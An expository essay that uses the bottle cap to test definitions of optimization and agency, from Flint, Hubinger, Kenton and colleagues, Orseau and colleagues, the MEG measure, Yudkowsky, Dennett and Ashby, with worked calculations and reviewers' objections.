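| Cap | 0.97 | 0 |
| Machine without a cap | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Cap and machine | 0.998 | 0.998 |

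The cap is a better choice than the machine for keeping a full bottle full until next month, because it is much better at retention. But it has no recovery, so a bottle that starts empty stays empty.

With the machine, the bottle's starting state soon makes little difference. A bottle that starts empty has a 0.5 chance of holding water after one day, 0.65 after two and about 0.70 after three. For one that starts full, the chances are 0.8, 0.74 and 0.72. This is a probabilistic form of convergence. The machine doesn't strictly meet condition 1, because the open bottle keeps losing its water, but Flint's definition requires only a "tendency", and the bottle tends to return to the target.

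A capped bottle that started full is more likely to hold water than an open one with a machine for only about the first eleven months. Leaks are rare with the cap on, but nothing undoes them, so after five years the capped bottle's chance of holding water is down to 0.16, while the open bottle's is still 0.71.

A with-and-without comparison can rank the cap and the machine in the opposite order. If we start with a full bottle and use an open one as the baseline, the cap averages about 9.4 bits over 30 days and the machine about 6.9. If we start with an empty bottle, the cap scores zero and the machine's score is infinite, because an empty bottle without a machine has no chance of filling up in this example. Flint's test gives the same results whether the bottle starts full or empty, because it covers all the starting states together.

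The system in the last row of the table is harder to divide up. Adding a cap to the machine raises the chance of finding water from 0.71 to 0.998, so the cap is a useful part of a system that converges. Flint wouldn't conclude that the cap has become an optimizer, for the same reason Flint declined to say whether the liver is one.

### Measuring how much a system optimizes

Flint regards optimization as a matter of degree. One way to measure it came up when a reader asked about a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. Flint suggested looking at the size of the target set relative to the basin, which are the same size for the rock, so that its degree of optimization is zero. If we put this on the same scale as Yudkowsky's measure, the score is

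bits = log₂(size of *B* / size of *T*).

For the capped bottle, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0 bits, whereas the same bottle scored about 2.8 × 10²⁶ bits when we counted molecule by molecule. The target set is equally small in both calculations, but the earlier one compared it with every possible arrangement of the water in the room, while Flint's definition compares it only with the arrangements that lead to the target. A machine that could collect the water from anywhere in the room and put it back would have nearly every possible arrangement in its basin, so it would score about 2.8 × 10²⁶ bits under Flint's definition too.

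The ratio also deals with an awkward fact about the *open* bottle, which is that it converges too. Its water evaporates and spreads through the room, from almost any starting arrangement. Flint considers the same problem for the universe as a whole, which evolves toward maximum disorder. Since nearly all possible states of the universe are already close to maximum disorder, the target is almost as large as the basin, and Flint concludes that the universe is at best an extremely weak optimizing system. The same goes for water spreading through a room. (Strictly, the open bottle then scores slightly above zero for spreading its water and the capped bottle exactly zero for keeping it, which is not a ranking that anyone would have guessed.)

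Flint's other measure is robustness, which depends on how many kinds of perturbation the system can withstand and how large they can be. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom even if we move it or change its speed, but it won't get past a barrier, and it won't roll at all if we turn it into a cube. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift it over the barrier. This makes the system more robust to barriers, so Flint says it optimizes more strongly.

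The robot also makes the system more fragile in a different way. Very few microscopic changes would stop a ball from rolling downhill, but changing a single bit in the robot's memory might disable it. So robustness can be a single number only if somebody decides how to weigh different kinds of perturbation against each other.

The water stays in a capped bottle when we tip it over, shake it or carry it around in a bag. Since none of these perturbations takes the water out, the system never has to return to the target set. On Flint's account, robustness measures how strongly a system converges, so the capped bottle has no convergence to measure, even though it would look fairly robust if we simply counted the perturbations it survives. Some people think this account leaves out things whose job is to guard what is already there.

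### What reviewers made of the definition

Rohin Shah, who summarized the essay in the Alignment Newsletter in June 2020, thought it was significantly better than earlier attempts to define optimization. He had argued before that a definition should depend on how a system behaves in new situations, and Flint's does, because it includes how the system responds to perturbations. He also liked that it doesn't need a sharp boundary between an agent and its environment. He explained the cap example by saying that a cap doesn't fill a bottle with water if the bottle didn't start out full.

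In a comment on the essay, Shah suggested a way to apply its definition to the parts of a system. An object *solves a task* if adding it to an environment turns the environment into an optimizing system for the task's target set. By this standard, the refilling machine solves the task of having water in the bottle, while the cap doesn't. This is another comparison between having the object and not having it, but it looks at whether the system converges, so the cap's effect on a bottle that is already full no longer counts.

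Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, was more critical. In her review of *The ground of optimization*, she agreed that the definition was a useful perspective but found little new in it. She pointed out that it is essentially the standard definition of an attractor, and that the part about perturbations is redundant because a system that reaches the target from everywhere in the basin will also reach it after any push that leaves it in the basin.

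Flint and Kosoy partly agreed, since Flint had said that the concept was very close to that of a system with attractors. But Flint had been unsure whether the theory covers systems that converge in some respects but not others, as when a ball settles at the bottom of a valley and nothing else about the valley changes. Kosoy replied that this is completely standard.

She is right about a single push, but repeated pushes are different. Suppose the open bottle becomes so leaky that it has a 90% chance of losing its water each day. The machine can recover from any one loss, so the empty bottle is still in the basin. But the chance that the bottle holds water settles at 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36, so it is empty most of the time. Whether a system can cope with continual disturbance depends on how quickly it recovers as well as which states it can recover from.

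McGehee had a similar problem in mind when he defined the "intensity" of an attractor, which measures how large a disturbance it can withstand. He was interested in computer simulations, where small rounding errors at every step can keep a researcher from finding an attractor whose intensity is too low. This seems a good reason to keep perturbations in the definition, though Flint would need to say how large they are and how often they occur.

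Kosoy's main objection was that the definition leaves out learning. She saw agency as optimization plus learning, meaning that an agent can steer many possible worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. She thought learning was essential for thinking about the risks from AI. If we worried about optimization in general, we would have to include pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming, because it optimizes for higher temperatures. These are serious risks, but they need very different solutions.

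This is a good objection to using Flint's definition to define an agent, but a weaker one to using it to define optimization, which is a separate ingredient in Kosoy's own formula. The verdict on the cap doesn't change, since a cap neither converges nor learns.

She had a smaller complaint about the target set. A state is either in the set or not, whereas it is more natural to say that an agent prefers some states to others by varying amounts. One of Flint's readers gave the example of somebody who wants to travel as fast as possible. No speed would satisfy this person, so there is no target set to reach.

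Flint accepted that the definition can't handle such a case, but was wary of replacing the target set with a ranking of states, because for any system we can make up a ranking on which it always moves upward. We could require the ranking to be simple, but Flint found that "quite dicey". The same problem arose with the objective that gives a bottle cap the highest score for doing whatever it does. With a target set, we can at least push the system out of the set and see whether it returns.

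### Optimizers that don't impress anyone

The definition excludes the bottle cap but includes other systems that are hardly more lifelike. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is an optimizing system. One reader asked about a metal bar, in which the temperature evens out from almost any starting distribution. Another asked about a black hole in the middle of a galaxy, and Flint agreed that this would count, as would a large planet that eventually absorbs the smaller ones near it. Flint took such cases to show that the definition wasn't yet a very good account of agency.

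Mathematicians have had similar trouble with the word "attractor". *Attraction and Repulsion* describes in a footnote a talk to evolutionary biologists who objected strongly to the term because to them it implied a supernatural or purposeful force controlling evolution. The footnote explains that the word only describes where typical paths go, and that nothing in the attractor pulls them there. Someone who calls a ball in a valley an optimizing system could say the same about "optimizing".

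As of March 2026, the Dovetail research group still considered the problem open. Its page *Defining optimization* says that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, although people tend to feel they know one when they see it. The page lists both the bottle cap and simple attractors among the difficult cases. Of the two, the group is willing to count only the attractors as optimizers, though "boring" ones.

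Counting a marble in a bowl as an optimizer, but not a bottle cap, makes sense if recovery is what matters. The marble gets to the bottom of the bowl from anywhere on the side, while the capped bottle can only keep the water it already has. But someone who rejected the cap because it has no sensors and can't respond to anything will find it strange to count the marble, which has no sensors either.

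Flint offers a way to separate the marble from more agent-like systems by asking how easily we could give the system a different target. A few tiny changes to a robot's memory could make it carry a vase to a different place just as reliably. To make a tree grow leaves of a different shape, we would have to alter the DNA in all of its cells at once. A microscopic change to a valley generally won't make a marble roll to a different spot, so we would have to dig.

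## Definitions by internal workings, adaptation and best prediction

A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl and a cap keeps water in a bottle, but neither takes in information or computes anything. Someone who thinks the two belong in the same category will want a definition that doesn't depend on where the system ends up. It could depend instead on what happens inside the object, whether the object would act differently in a different world, or how best to predict its behavior. Each of these approaches can exclude the cap without mentioning basins of attraction.

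### Search inside the system

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through a set of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for ones that score well on an objective function it explicitly represents. Whether a system meets this definition depends on the algorithm it physically runs, so two systems could behave identically even though only one is an optimizer.

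A route planner on a phone is an optimizer in this sense. It generates possible routes, estimates how long each would take and returns the fastest. A programmer can point to the code for each step.

The cap has one shape and stays where somebody screwed it on. It contains no list of other shapes or positions to search through, nothing in it compares outcomes, and no part of it represents the water being in the bottle. A cap that sealed perfectly would also fail the test, because the test does not measure how well the cap seals the bottle.

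Filan wanted a definition of this kind. In a review of his own post, he wrote that the post expresses the view that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works, and that this view shapes his research. His example was gradient ascent, an algorithm that repeatedly takes a small step in whichever direction raises a score. He calls it an optimization algorithm because he can tell that each step improves the score a bit, which a programmer can establish by reading the code. But he knew of no adequate definition.

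Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, came to a similar view while discussing Flint's essay. He pointed out that flicking the off switch on a powerful AI is a tiny physical change, but it turns a strong optimizer into a system that doesn't optimize at all. Ngo argued that we can't measure the size of perturbations in an interesting way unless we already know which part of the system does the optimizing. He preferred to define optimization by the computation a system carries out. Because he thought it better to be "vaguely right than precisely wrong", he suggested as a first attempt that an agent is an optimizer if it plans toward some goal using abstractions.

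A commenter on Filan's post proposed a simpler test, with three requirements:

1. The object has some awareness of the state of a system.
2. It has at least two possible behaviors that affect that system.
3. A connection between the awareness and the behavior tends to increase some objective function.

The cap fails because it does not sense the water and can do only one thing. The liver passes for some objectives but not for income, because it senses the state of the blood, which is a very poor guide to a person's finances. The refilling machine from the earlier example also passes, because it detects whether the bottle is empty, can either refill it or not, and refills it when it is empty.

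The commenter was less sure about bubbles in boiling water, which move toward lower pressure. They count as optimizers only if we say that a bubble has the "option" of moving some other way, and the commenter was happy to leave this fuzzy. The marble raises the same difficulty. It would roll left on a different slope, so whether it has two possible behaviors depends on what we mean by "possible". The test gives a clear answer for the cap mainly because the cap does so little.

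### What the search requirement leaves out

The refilling machine passes the commenter's test but fails Hubinger and colleagues' test because it doesn't search through alternatives. A thermostat fails their test for the same reason.

More sophisticated controllers can also fail the search definition. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski describes a guided missile that keeps a simple model of where its target is and steers by a formula. The missile represents its objective and calculates how to achieve it, but if it never compares different courses, it isn't an optimizer by that definition, whereas a chess program is. Demski thought that putting a search inside a controller was the best known way to make it powerful, but that things start to look like agents somewhere before they contain a search.

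Flint counts a tree that grows a new branch after losing one as an optimizing system. Hubinger and colleagues instead say that evolution did the optimizing, just as the designer did for the bottle cap. Their view seems less convincing for the tree than for the cap, because the tree constantly responds to its surroundings and the cap never does.

Whether this is a serious fault depends on what we want the definition to do. Hubinger and colleagues worry about AI systems that push the world in a consistent but unsafe direction. They assume that a system with an internal search is likely to do this, though they admit it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Demski thought a controller without search could also go badly wrong, though not by explicitly planning to deceive anyone. A programmer like Filan's would want a warning about such a controller but wouldn't get one from the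 search definition.

Hubinger and colleagues call evolution an optimizer, at least as a first approximation, but nothing in nature contains an explicit representation of fitness. One critic argued that evolution therefore doesn't meet their definition. The critic added that evolution can go in circles, as it does with the throat colors of side-blotched lizards, which makes it hard to say what single objective it could be optimizing.

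The best reply to the critic questioned the requirement of explicit representation. Consider a program that repeats the following update:

*y* ← *y*(1.5 − *xy*²/2)

With *x* = 4 and a starting value of 0.3, *y* becomes 0.396, 0.470, then 0.497, and settles at 0.5, which is 1/√4. The program finds the *y* that makes the difference between *x* and 1/*y*² as small as possible, but that difference appears nowhere in the code. Flint's program for the square root of 2 also uses the slope of its objective function without calculating the function's value. It would be strange to say that these programs don't optimize just because the programmer took a shortcut.

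The commenter who gave this reply suggested a looser requirement, that we should be able to deduce the objective fairly easily by inspecting how the process works, without having to run the whole process and then make up an objective to fit the result.

This repair is sensible, but it excludes the cap only because the cap does not search. An engineer who had never seen a bottle cap could quickly work out from its thread and seal that it is meant to keep liquid in a container. That purpose is at least as easy to deduce as the purpose of that one-line program. Unlike the cap, the program tries a value, corrects it and tries again.

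Systems that steer nothing can also meet the search requirement. A commenter on *Selection vs Control* pointed out that a search takes place within a system's model of the world, so a system with a wrong model may fail to optimize anything outside itself. A route planner with a map of the wrong city would still be searching for the fastest route. Calling it an optimizer seems acceptable if the word refers to a kind of mechanism, but would be a mistake if the word refers to things that actually bring about some outcome.

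### Whether the object would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects. Good results alone don't make something an agent. In the paper's example, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything could, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a company that sets a price to maximize profit would probably set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

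They make this precise with a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

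and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now change *q* to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. Choosing right now succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that knows about the change will start choosing left.

For each ordinary variable, such as the mouse's choice or whether it gets the cheese, Kenton and colleagues add another variable for the rule that determines it. They then run experiments, real or imagined, that change one rule and show whether any other rule changes in response. They label a variable *V* as a decision, aimed at an outcome *W*, if the following conditions hold:

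- The rule for *V* responds to a change in the rule for *W*, even when *W* has no further effects.
- The response disappears when *V* no longer affects anything.

The mouse's choice passes the test. The mouse values getting the cheese even if nothing follows from it, and it would have no reason to change its choice if that choice didn't affect where it went. The test also separates the goal from the means. If getting the cheese no longer depended on the mouse's position, the mouse would stop adapting to how slippery the ice was, so it values its position only as a means to the cheese.

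To apply this to the bottle, let *V* be the cap's position and *W* be whether the water stays in. Suppose we fit the bottle with a drain that opens whenever the cap is on, so that keeping the cap on lets the water out. The cap stays on anyway, so its position isn't a decision and the cap isn't an agent.

The condition about effects disappearing excludes a less obvious case that could look like adaptation. If we put the bottle in a hot car, the water evaporates faster, so the rule for the water changes, and the plastic cap may expand. This is excluded because the cap would expand just as much on the dashboard, where it has no effect on the water.

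The test also handles some of the cases that caused trouble for with-and-without comparisons. If good health suddenly began to reduce Filan's income, his liver would keep working the same way, so it isn't optimizing his bank balance. If someone changed the rules of Go and told Filan, he would choose different moves, even with Shin Jinseo standing behind him.

Suppose we alter a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent by itself. But if its designers had known about the altered heater, they would probably have designed it differently, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent.

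The same is true of bottle caps. If cap designers learn that bottles will have wider necks, they will make wider caps. If they learn about the drain, they will stop selling caps for those bottles. So a cap together with its design process is an agent, even though the cap alone isn't.

The adaptation test therefore doesn't distinguish caps from thermostats, with or without their designers, although Demski and Flint both distinguish them. The refilling machine also fails the test. If its hose began sucking water out of bottles, the machine would still switch the hose on whenever it found an empty bottle.

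Kenton and colleagues were defining agents, so excluding thermostats isn't necessarily a mistake. They see the exclusion as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But a definition of an optimizer that requires adaptation is too strict, unless we are willing to say that a thermostat doesn't optimize for anything.

It could also be too strict for the programmer worried about a controller. Kenton and colleagues say that a controller produced by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent after training, because its policy no longer changes, and that the agent is the training process. A controller that plans might still count as an agent if it could use information about new effects of its actions, but the programmer would have to find a way to give it that information.

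The method provably identifies the right decisions and goals if several assumptions hold, including that the agents maximize expected utility and can notice the experimental changes. Without the stronger assumptions, the method can mislabel something as a decision.

### The simplest good prediction

Yudkowsky excludes the cap by asking what we gain from calling it an optimizer. Suppose a friend tells us what some mind wants and how capable it is. According to *Measuring Optimization Power*, this is worth knowing only if it shortens our description of what happens by more than the length of the friend's message, and if there is no better description that avoids talking about optimization. If a coin always comes up heads, for example, we gain nothing by saying that it *wants* to come up heads.

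The cap is like the coin. "It is trying to keep the water in" predicts that water will stay in the bottle. "It is a rigid piece of plastic that fits tightly over the neck" predicts this too, and also that the cap will keep rain out but won't stop water leaking through a crack in the glass. The mechanical description is about as short and makes more correct predictions.

Having only one task is another reason not to call the cap an optimizer. A comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* explains that for a single problem, stating the goal may be hardly shorter than stating the output. A chess player's goal helps predict thousands of different moves, but the cap's supposed goal only helps predict that it will stay in place.

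Yudkowsky says that talk of optimization becomes useful when we can disturb a system so much that we can't predict its steps, but can still predict a narrow final outcome. A capped bottle of water seems to fit this description, because if we shake it, we can't predict where each drop will go, but we can predict that the water will end up in the bottle. However, we can predict that just from knowing that the bottle is closed, without predicting how the water will splash.

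Filan objected that surely some systems are optimizers even though they are easier to predict from their code. He had in mind systems that fall short of the best possible result in complicated ways. For example, a short chess program might search three moves ahead and have an odd weakness in how it values bishops. We would often guess its next move wrong if we assumed that it plays well, but we would get the move right every time by running the code. The code is the better description, so Yudkowsky's condition seems to exclude the program, even though it compares moves and picks the one with the highest score.

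In the post, Yudkowsky acknowledges that the condition depends on the observer. He calls it an epistemic criterion more than a physical one, and accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of humans as pursuing goals, because it could model our brains like the moving parts of a machine. Filan, who thinks agency is a mechanical fact, can't accept this, since whether a controller contains an optimizer shouldn't depend on how much computing power the observer has.

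In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, one reader felt that finding the highest of many peaks takes a more powerful optimizer than climbing a single hill. Yudkowsky replied that this was about effort, and that what is hard for one mind may be easy for another. He thought the reader's argument implied that playing checkers requires no optimization power, since a program can now play it provably correctly, as predictably as water runs downhill. According to a later comment, the program does count as an optimizer, and as the most powerful one possible for that game, whether or not it is deterministic. This seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with a test that depends on whether we have a better description.

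The idea of choosing whichever way of thinking predicts best comes from Dennett, who called these ways of thinking "stances". We take the physical stance when we predict what an object will do from the laws of physics and what we know about its makeup, the design stance when we assume it will work as its designer intended, and the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The physical and design stances both work well for a bottle cap. Someone who knows nothing about plastics can still predict what a cap will do from knowing what caps are for, which may be another reason people are tempted to call it an optimizer.

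Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between the physical and intentional stances into a calculation. They call something a device when we describe it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent when we describe it by a goal. Their method gives each possible description a weight, usually higher for simpler ones, and works out how probable the observed behavior would be under each. If *M*_agent and *M*_device are the resulting weighted averages, and the two kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives

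*P*(agent | behavior) = *M*_agent / (*M*_agent + *M*_device).

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with four colored balloons. Described as a device, the triangle responded only to the kind of square in front of it and to its own last move. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, and so about 10¹⁴ rules. Described as an agent, the triangle had the goal of reaching one particular balloon of the four. The device description worked better for some paths, and the agent description for others.

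The paper also discusses some cases informally. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so physics predicts its path better. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. For the network that picks moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, the mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, while the goal of winning at Go is easy to state.

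The AlphaGo example partly answers Filan. Even when we have a system's complete code, we can predict its behavior better with the intentional stance if the code is long enough. But this doesn't help with his short programs. The example also shows how sharply this approach differs from the search definition. Orseau and colleagues would treat AlphaGo's network as an agent even without the search that normally accompanies it, while Hubinger and colleagues would call the network an optimizer only if they found a search inside it.

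For a rough version of the calculation for the cap, suppose that the device description "it stays closed" takes 10 bits to write down and the goal "keep the water in" takes 20. Both predict perfectly that the cap will stay on. If each description's weight halves with every extra bit, and we ignore all other descriptions, the probability that the cap is an agent is

2⁻²⁰ / (2⁻²⁰ + 2⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.001.

Further observation won't change this probability, because both descriptions are always right. It depends only on their lengths. In a language where the goal took only 8 bits, it would be 0.8.

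Kenton and colleagues object that a system with very few possible behaviors has a description too short to compress. They also object that the method depends only on what a system actually does, so it could count the rock in the pipe as an agent.

The weights are difficult to choose for more complicated systems too. A device description can include a program that works out what an agent with a given goal would do, so if only length matters, the intentional description can be shorter by at most the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues consider also penalizing descriptions that take a long time to compute, but this can penalize device descriptions so heavily that everything seems to be an agent. One of their remedies is to double the length of every goal. For the cap with the 8-bit goal, this would lower the probability from 0.8 to about 0.015.

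### Goal-directedness as a number

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett. It measures how much better we can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random, which avoids comparing description lengths.

Let *U* be a utility function, and let *π* be the system's policy, meaning the probability that it takes each option in each situation. For each level of expected utility that is possible, we find the policy that achieves this level and is otherwise as random as possible. These maximum-entropy policies represent agents that pursue *U* with different degrees of skill. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses whichever of them, *π*′, predicts the system best:

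MEG_*U*(*π*) = max_*π*′ *E*_*π* [ Σ_*D* ( log *π*′(*D* | Pa_*D*) − log(1/|dom(*D*)|) ) ]

The sum runs over the decisions *D*. Pa_*D* stands for whatever directly influences a decision, such as what the system observes, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options. The logarithms are natural. The score is at least 0 and at most the sum of log |dom(*D*)| over all decisions.

In one example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right, with equal probability, and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best model predicts each move with an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores log 2, or 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

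We can score the cap against the goal of still having water in the bottle after 30 days. If we describe the cap as a rigid object with one possible state, |dom(*D*)| is 1. Any model predicts that state with certainty, but so does a random guess, so the score is log 1 − log 1 = 0.

Suppose instead that we describe the cap as either closed or open. On the earlier figures, the water has a 97% chance of still being there if the cap is closed and a 0.12% chance if it is open. The cap is always closed, which is the better option, so the best model gives "closed" a probability of 1, while a random guess gives it ½. The score is log 1 − log ½ = 0.69, the same as for the perfect mouse.

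The score varies a lot with the model and with how people use the cap:

| Model of the cap | Behavior | MEG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One state | Closed | 0 |
| Closed or open | Always closed | 0.69 |
| Closed or open | Closed 90% of the time | 0.37 |
| Closed or open | Always open | 0.69 |
| Closed or open, decided anew on each of 30 days | Always closed | 20.8 |
| Closed or open, with the owner wanting the water out half the time | Always closed | 0 |

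The two-state model gives a positive score because it treats "open" as something the cap could have done. The cap can be open, but a person has to put it on or take it off, and the model leaves that person out. The score correctly reflects that the cap's position looks like a good choice for keeping water in a bottle, but it doesn't identify who made that choice.

A cap that is always off gets the same score as one that is always on, because reliably failing at a goal counts as much towards goal-directedness as reliably achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could make scores for reliable failure negative. That would give a cap lost in a drawer a negative score but wouldn't change the score of the cap on the bottle.

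They also measure goals in terms of variables other than the system's own actions. This rules out the trivial objective of doing exactly what the system does, which any deterministic system achieves perfectly. It doesn't exclude the cap either, because the goal here concerns the water and not the cap's position.

In the last row of the table, the owner wants the water to stay in half the time and to run out the other half, say to water a plant, and the goal is for the owner to get what they want. A cap that stays closed is right only half the time. No model of an agent pursuing this goal predicts the cap better than a coin toss, so the score is 0. A valve that opened when the owner wanted the water to run out and closed otherwise would score 0.69. So the measure can distinguish the cap from something that responds to what the owner wants, but only if the model includes situations in which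 staying closed is wrong.

This is close to what the adaptation test checks for. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the situations a system encounters, and suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish a system's true goals from goals that only fit its behavior so far. They also think looking inside a system could have advantages, but that measuring behavior is more practical for neural networks for now.

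Their experiments show how much the choice of goal matters. They used a simulated grid in which an agent has to reach a target without falling off a cliff. As they made the agent act more randomly, its score fell toward 0. They also made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four. The score for the official goal fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying. But when they instead scored the agent against the goal that best fit its behavior, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, which fits a goal that counts only those squares.

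The same thing can happen with a cap. Suppose it has four possible positions, three of which hold the water equally well, and we always find it in the tightest one. The cap scores log(4/3), or 0.29, for the goal of keeping the water in, and log 4, or 1.39, for the narrower goal of making the tightest possible seal.

More recent work has paid a lot of attention to the observer's part in such verdicts, as the title of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reflects. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), by Simon McGregor, Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues, takes a coinductive approach, using mathematics suited to processes that go on indefinitely. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that each of four essential conditions of agency depends on a frame of reference, and suggests that we could formalize Dennett's idea as a principle for choosing the frame that predicts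 or explains the most.

For the bottle cap, that principle would favor a frame that includes the hand. If we know that someone has just finished drinking, we can predict that they will soon put the cap back on, a prediction that neither the one-state nor the two-state model can make. In that frame, the person decides when the bottle is open and where the cap goes.

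## Whether keeping something in place can be optimizing

Flint excludes the capped bottle because its basin of attraction is no larger than its target set. One reader of *The ground of optimization* thought that requiring a larger basin needlessly ruled out goals of maintaining the status quo. The reader's example was a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible, and which stops caring about the set once something disturbs it.

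Suppose this AI controls a robot in the same room as the chess set. If a cat jumps onto the table, the robot lifts it off, and if the wind picks up, the robot closes the window. But if the cat knocks over a pawn, the robot leaves the pawn where it fell. No arrangement with a piece out of position leads back to the target set, so the basin equals the target set, as it does for the capped bottle.

This exclusion looks wrong. The robot watches for trouble, predicts what is about to happen and chooses a response, which makes it a much clearer case of an optimizer than a marble in a bowl. It gives up after one failure, but many ordinary goals can't be recovered once they are lost. A bodyguard can't revive a dead client, and someone who has let a secret slip can't make people forget it.

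The reader wanted to replace the target set with a utility function. Whether this helps depends on what the function measures. If it gives 1 when every piece is in position and 0 otherwise, the guard only keeps it at 1, so a test that requires rising utility excludes the guard too. If it counts the days the pieces have spent in position, it rises for as long as the guard succeeds, but it also rises if somebody glues the pieces to the board.

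### An intelligent bottle cap

A commenter on Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap, dedicated to staying on its bottle, with arms that can manufacture things. Humans couldn't expect to get it off. It would stay on in every circumstance where an ordinary cap does, and in many more. The commenter concluded that a genuine optimizer succeeds in a much larger set of environments, including hostile ones. On this view, just keeping something in place can be optimizing if it is robust enough.

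Another commenter asked how to count and weight the circumstances, since boulders outperform individual humans at some tasks under realistic conditions. The weights can matter a lot. Suppose an ordinary cap stays on unless somebody deliberately removes it, while the intelligent cap always stays on. If somebody tries to remove one cap in 1,000, the ordinary cap stays on 99.9% of the time, and the intelligent one is barely better. If somebody tries to remove half of them, the ordinary cap stays on only 50% of the time.

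We can rank these two caps without agreeing on weights, because the intelligent cap succeeds wherever the ordinary one does. We can't do this for a boulder and a night watchman that each block the entrance to a cave. The watchman might fall asleep, but he can stop an intruder who would use a crowbar to move the boulder. Which is more robust depends on how often intruders bring crowbars.

A steel cap welded to a steel bottle stays on in far more circumstances than a plastic screw cap, including most attempts to remove it by hand, but welding doesn't seem to bring a cap any closer to being an optimizer. The number of circumstances measures how good a cap is at staying on, and intelligence is only one way to improve that. An intelligent cap could respond differently to different attacks, perhaps by breaking a wrench or making itself a new thread, while the welded cap does the same thing whatever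 happens.

### The tortoise and the fencer

Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, compared rigid protection with skilled defense long before the bottle cap example appeared. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, analyzed both in terms of "essential variables", quantities such as blood volume that must stay within certain limits for an organism to survive.

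Ashby describes a regulator as something that stops variety from passing from a disturbance to an essential variable. Variety is the number of possibilities we can tell apart. In his example, a buyer chooses between two water baths by testing both for a day against similar disturbances. The better bath is the one whose temperature record gives the buyer less information about the disturbances.

Ashby considers two extreme ways of keeping something in place "fundamentally the same". One is a simple passive block, such as a tortoise's shell, which reduces all sorts of blows and bites to a negligible disturbance of the tissues inside. Tree bark, a seal's blubber and the human skull work in the same way. The other extreme is a fencer in a duel, who gets information about each attack before it arrives and meets it with an equally complex and mobile defense.

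Ashby knew that the fencer, unlike the shell, needs information. The fencer has to watch the opponent closely. But if the defense succeeds, the fencer's blood volume stays within normal limits, much as if there had been no duel.

A bottle cap is like the tortoise's shell, with the amount of water as the essential variable. The chess guard is like the fencer. A definition that counts anything that regulates in this sense as an optimizer correctly includes the guard, which Flint's definition leaves out, but it also includes the cap.

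Ashby's definition counts the cap as a regulator because it judges regulation by what happens to the essential variable. A doctor who measures only blood volume can't tell a skilled fencer from a clumsy one in armor. To tell whether a cap blocks variety, we also have to compare what happens to the water with what would have happened without the cap. Ashby was explaining how organisms survive, and a tortoise's shell does help it survive, so this isn't a criticism of him.

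### Counting the responses

Ashby's law of requisite variety separates the guard from the cap better than the general idea of regulation does. It limits how much a regulator can achieve by responding to disturbances. *Ashby Ch 11*, a summary of the chapter on the law, explains it with a game played on a table of outcomes. The disturbance sets the row, the regulator selects a column in response, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome.

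Suppose no column contains the same outcome twice, so that if the regulator always gives the same response, different disturbances always have different results. If we measure variety in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities, then

*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses).

For example, imagine that the chess set stands on a turntable. A motor is about to turn it clockwise by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A guard who has seen the motor's setting can add a clockwise turn, and wants the set to end up facing the same way every time. The final positions, in degrees, are:

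| Motor's setting | Guard can't add a turn | Guard can add 0 or 180 | Guard can add 0, 90, 180 or 270 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 180 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| 270 | 270 | 90 | 0 |

The four settings amount to 2 bits of variety. A guard with two responses has 1 bit, so at least 1 bit, or two possible final positions, remains. A guard needs four responses to remove all the variety.

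The guard also needs enough information. According to *Ashby Ch 11*, a regulator's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. If the guard can see only whether the motor's setting is below 180, it gets 1 bit of information, so at least two final positions are possible even if it can add any of the four turns.

Suppose a clamp holds the turntable still. The clamp does only one thing, so it has 0 bits of responses, yet the chess set always faces the same way. This doesn't break the law, because the clamp violates the law's assumption. Every disturbance has the same outcome in the clamp's column. Similarly, a bottle cap keeps the water in whether we tip the bottle left or right, without having to do anything different.

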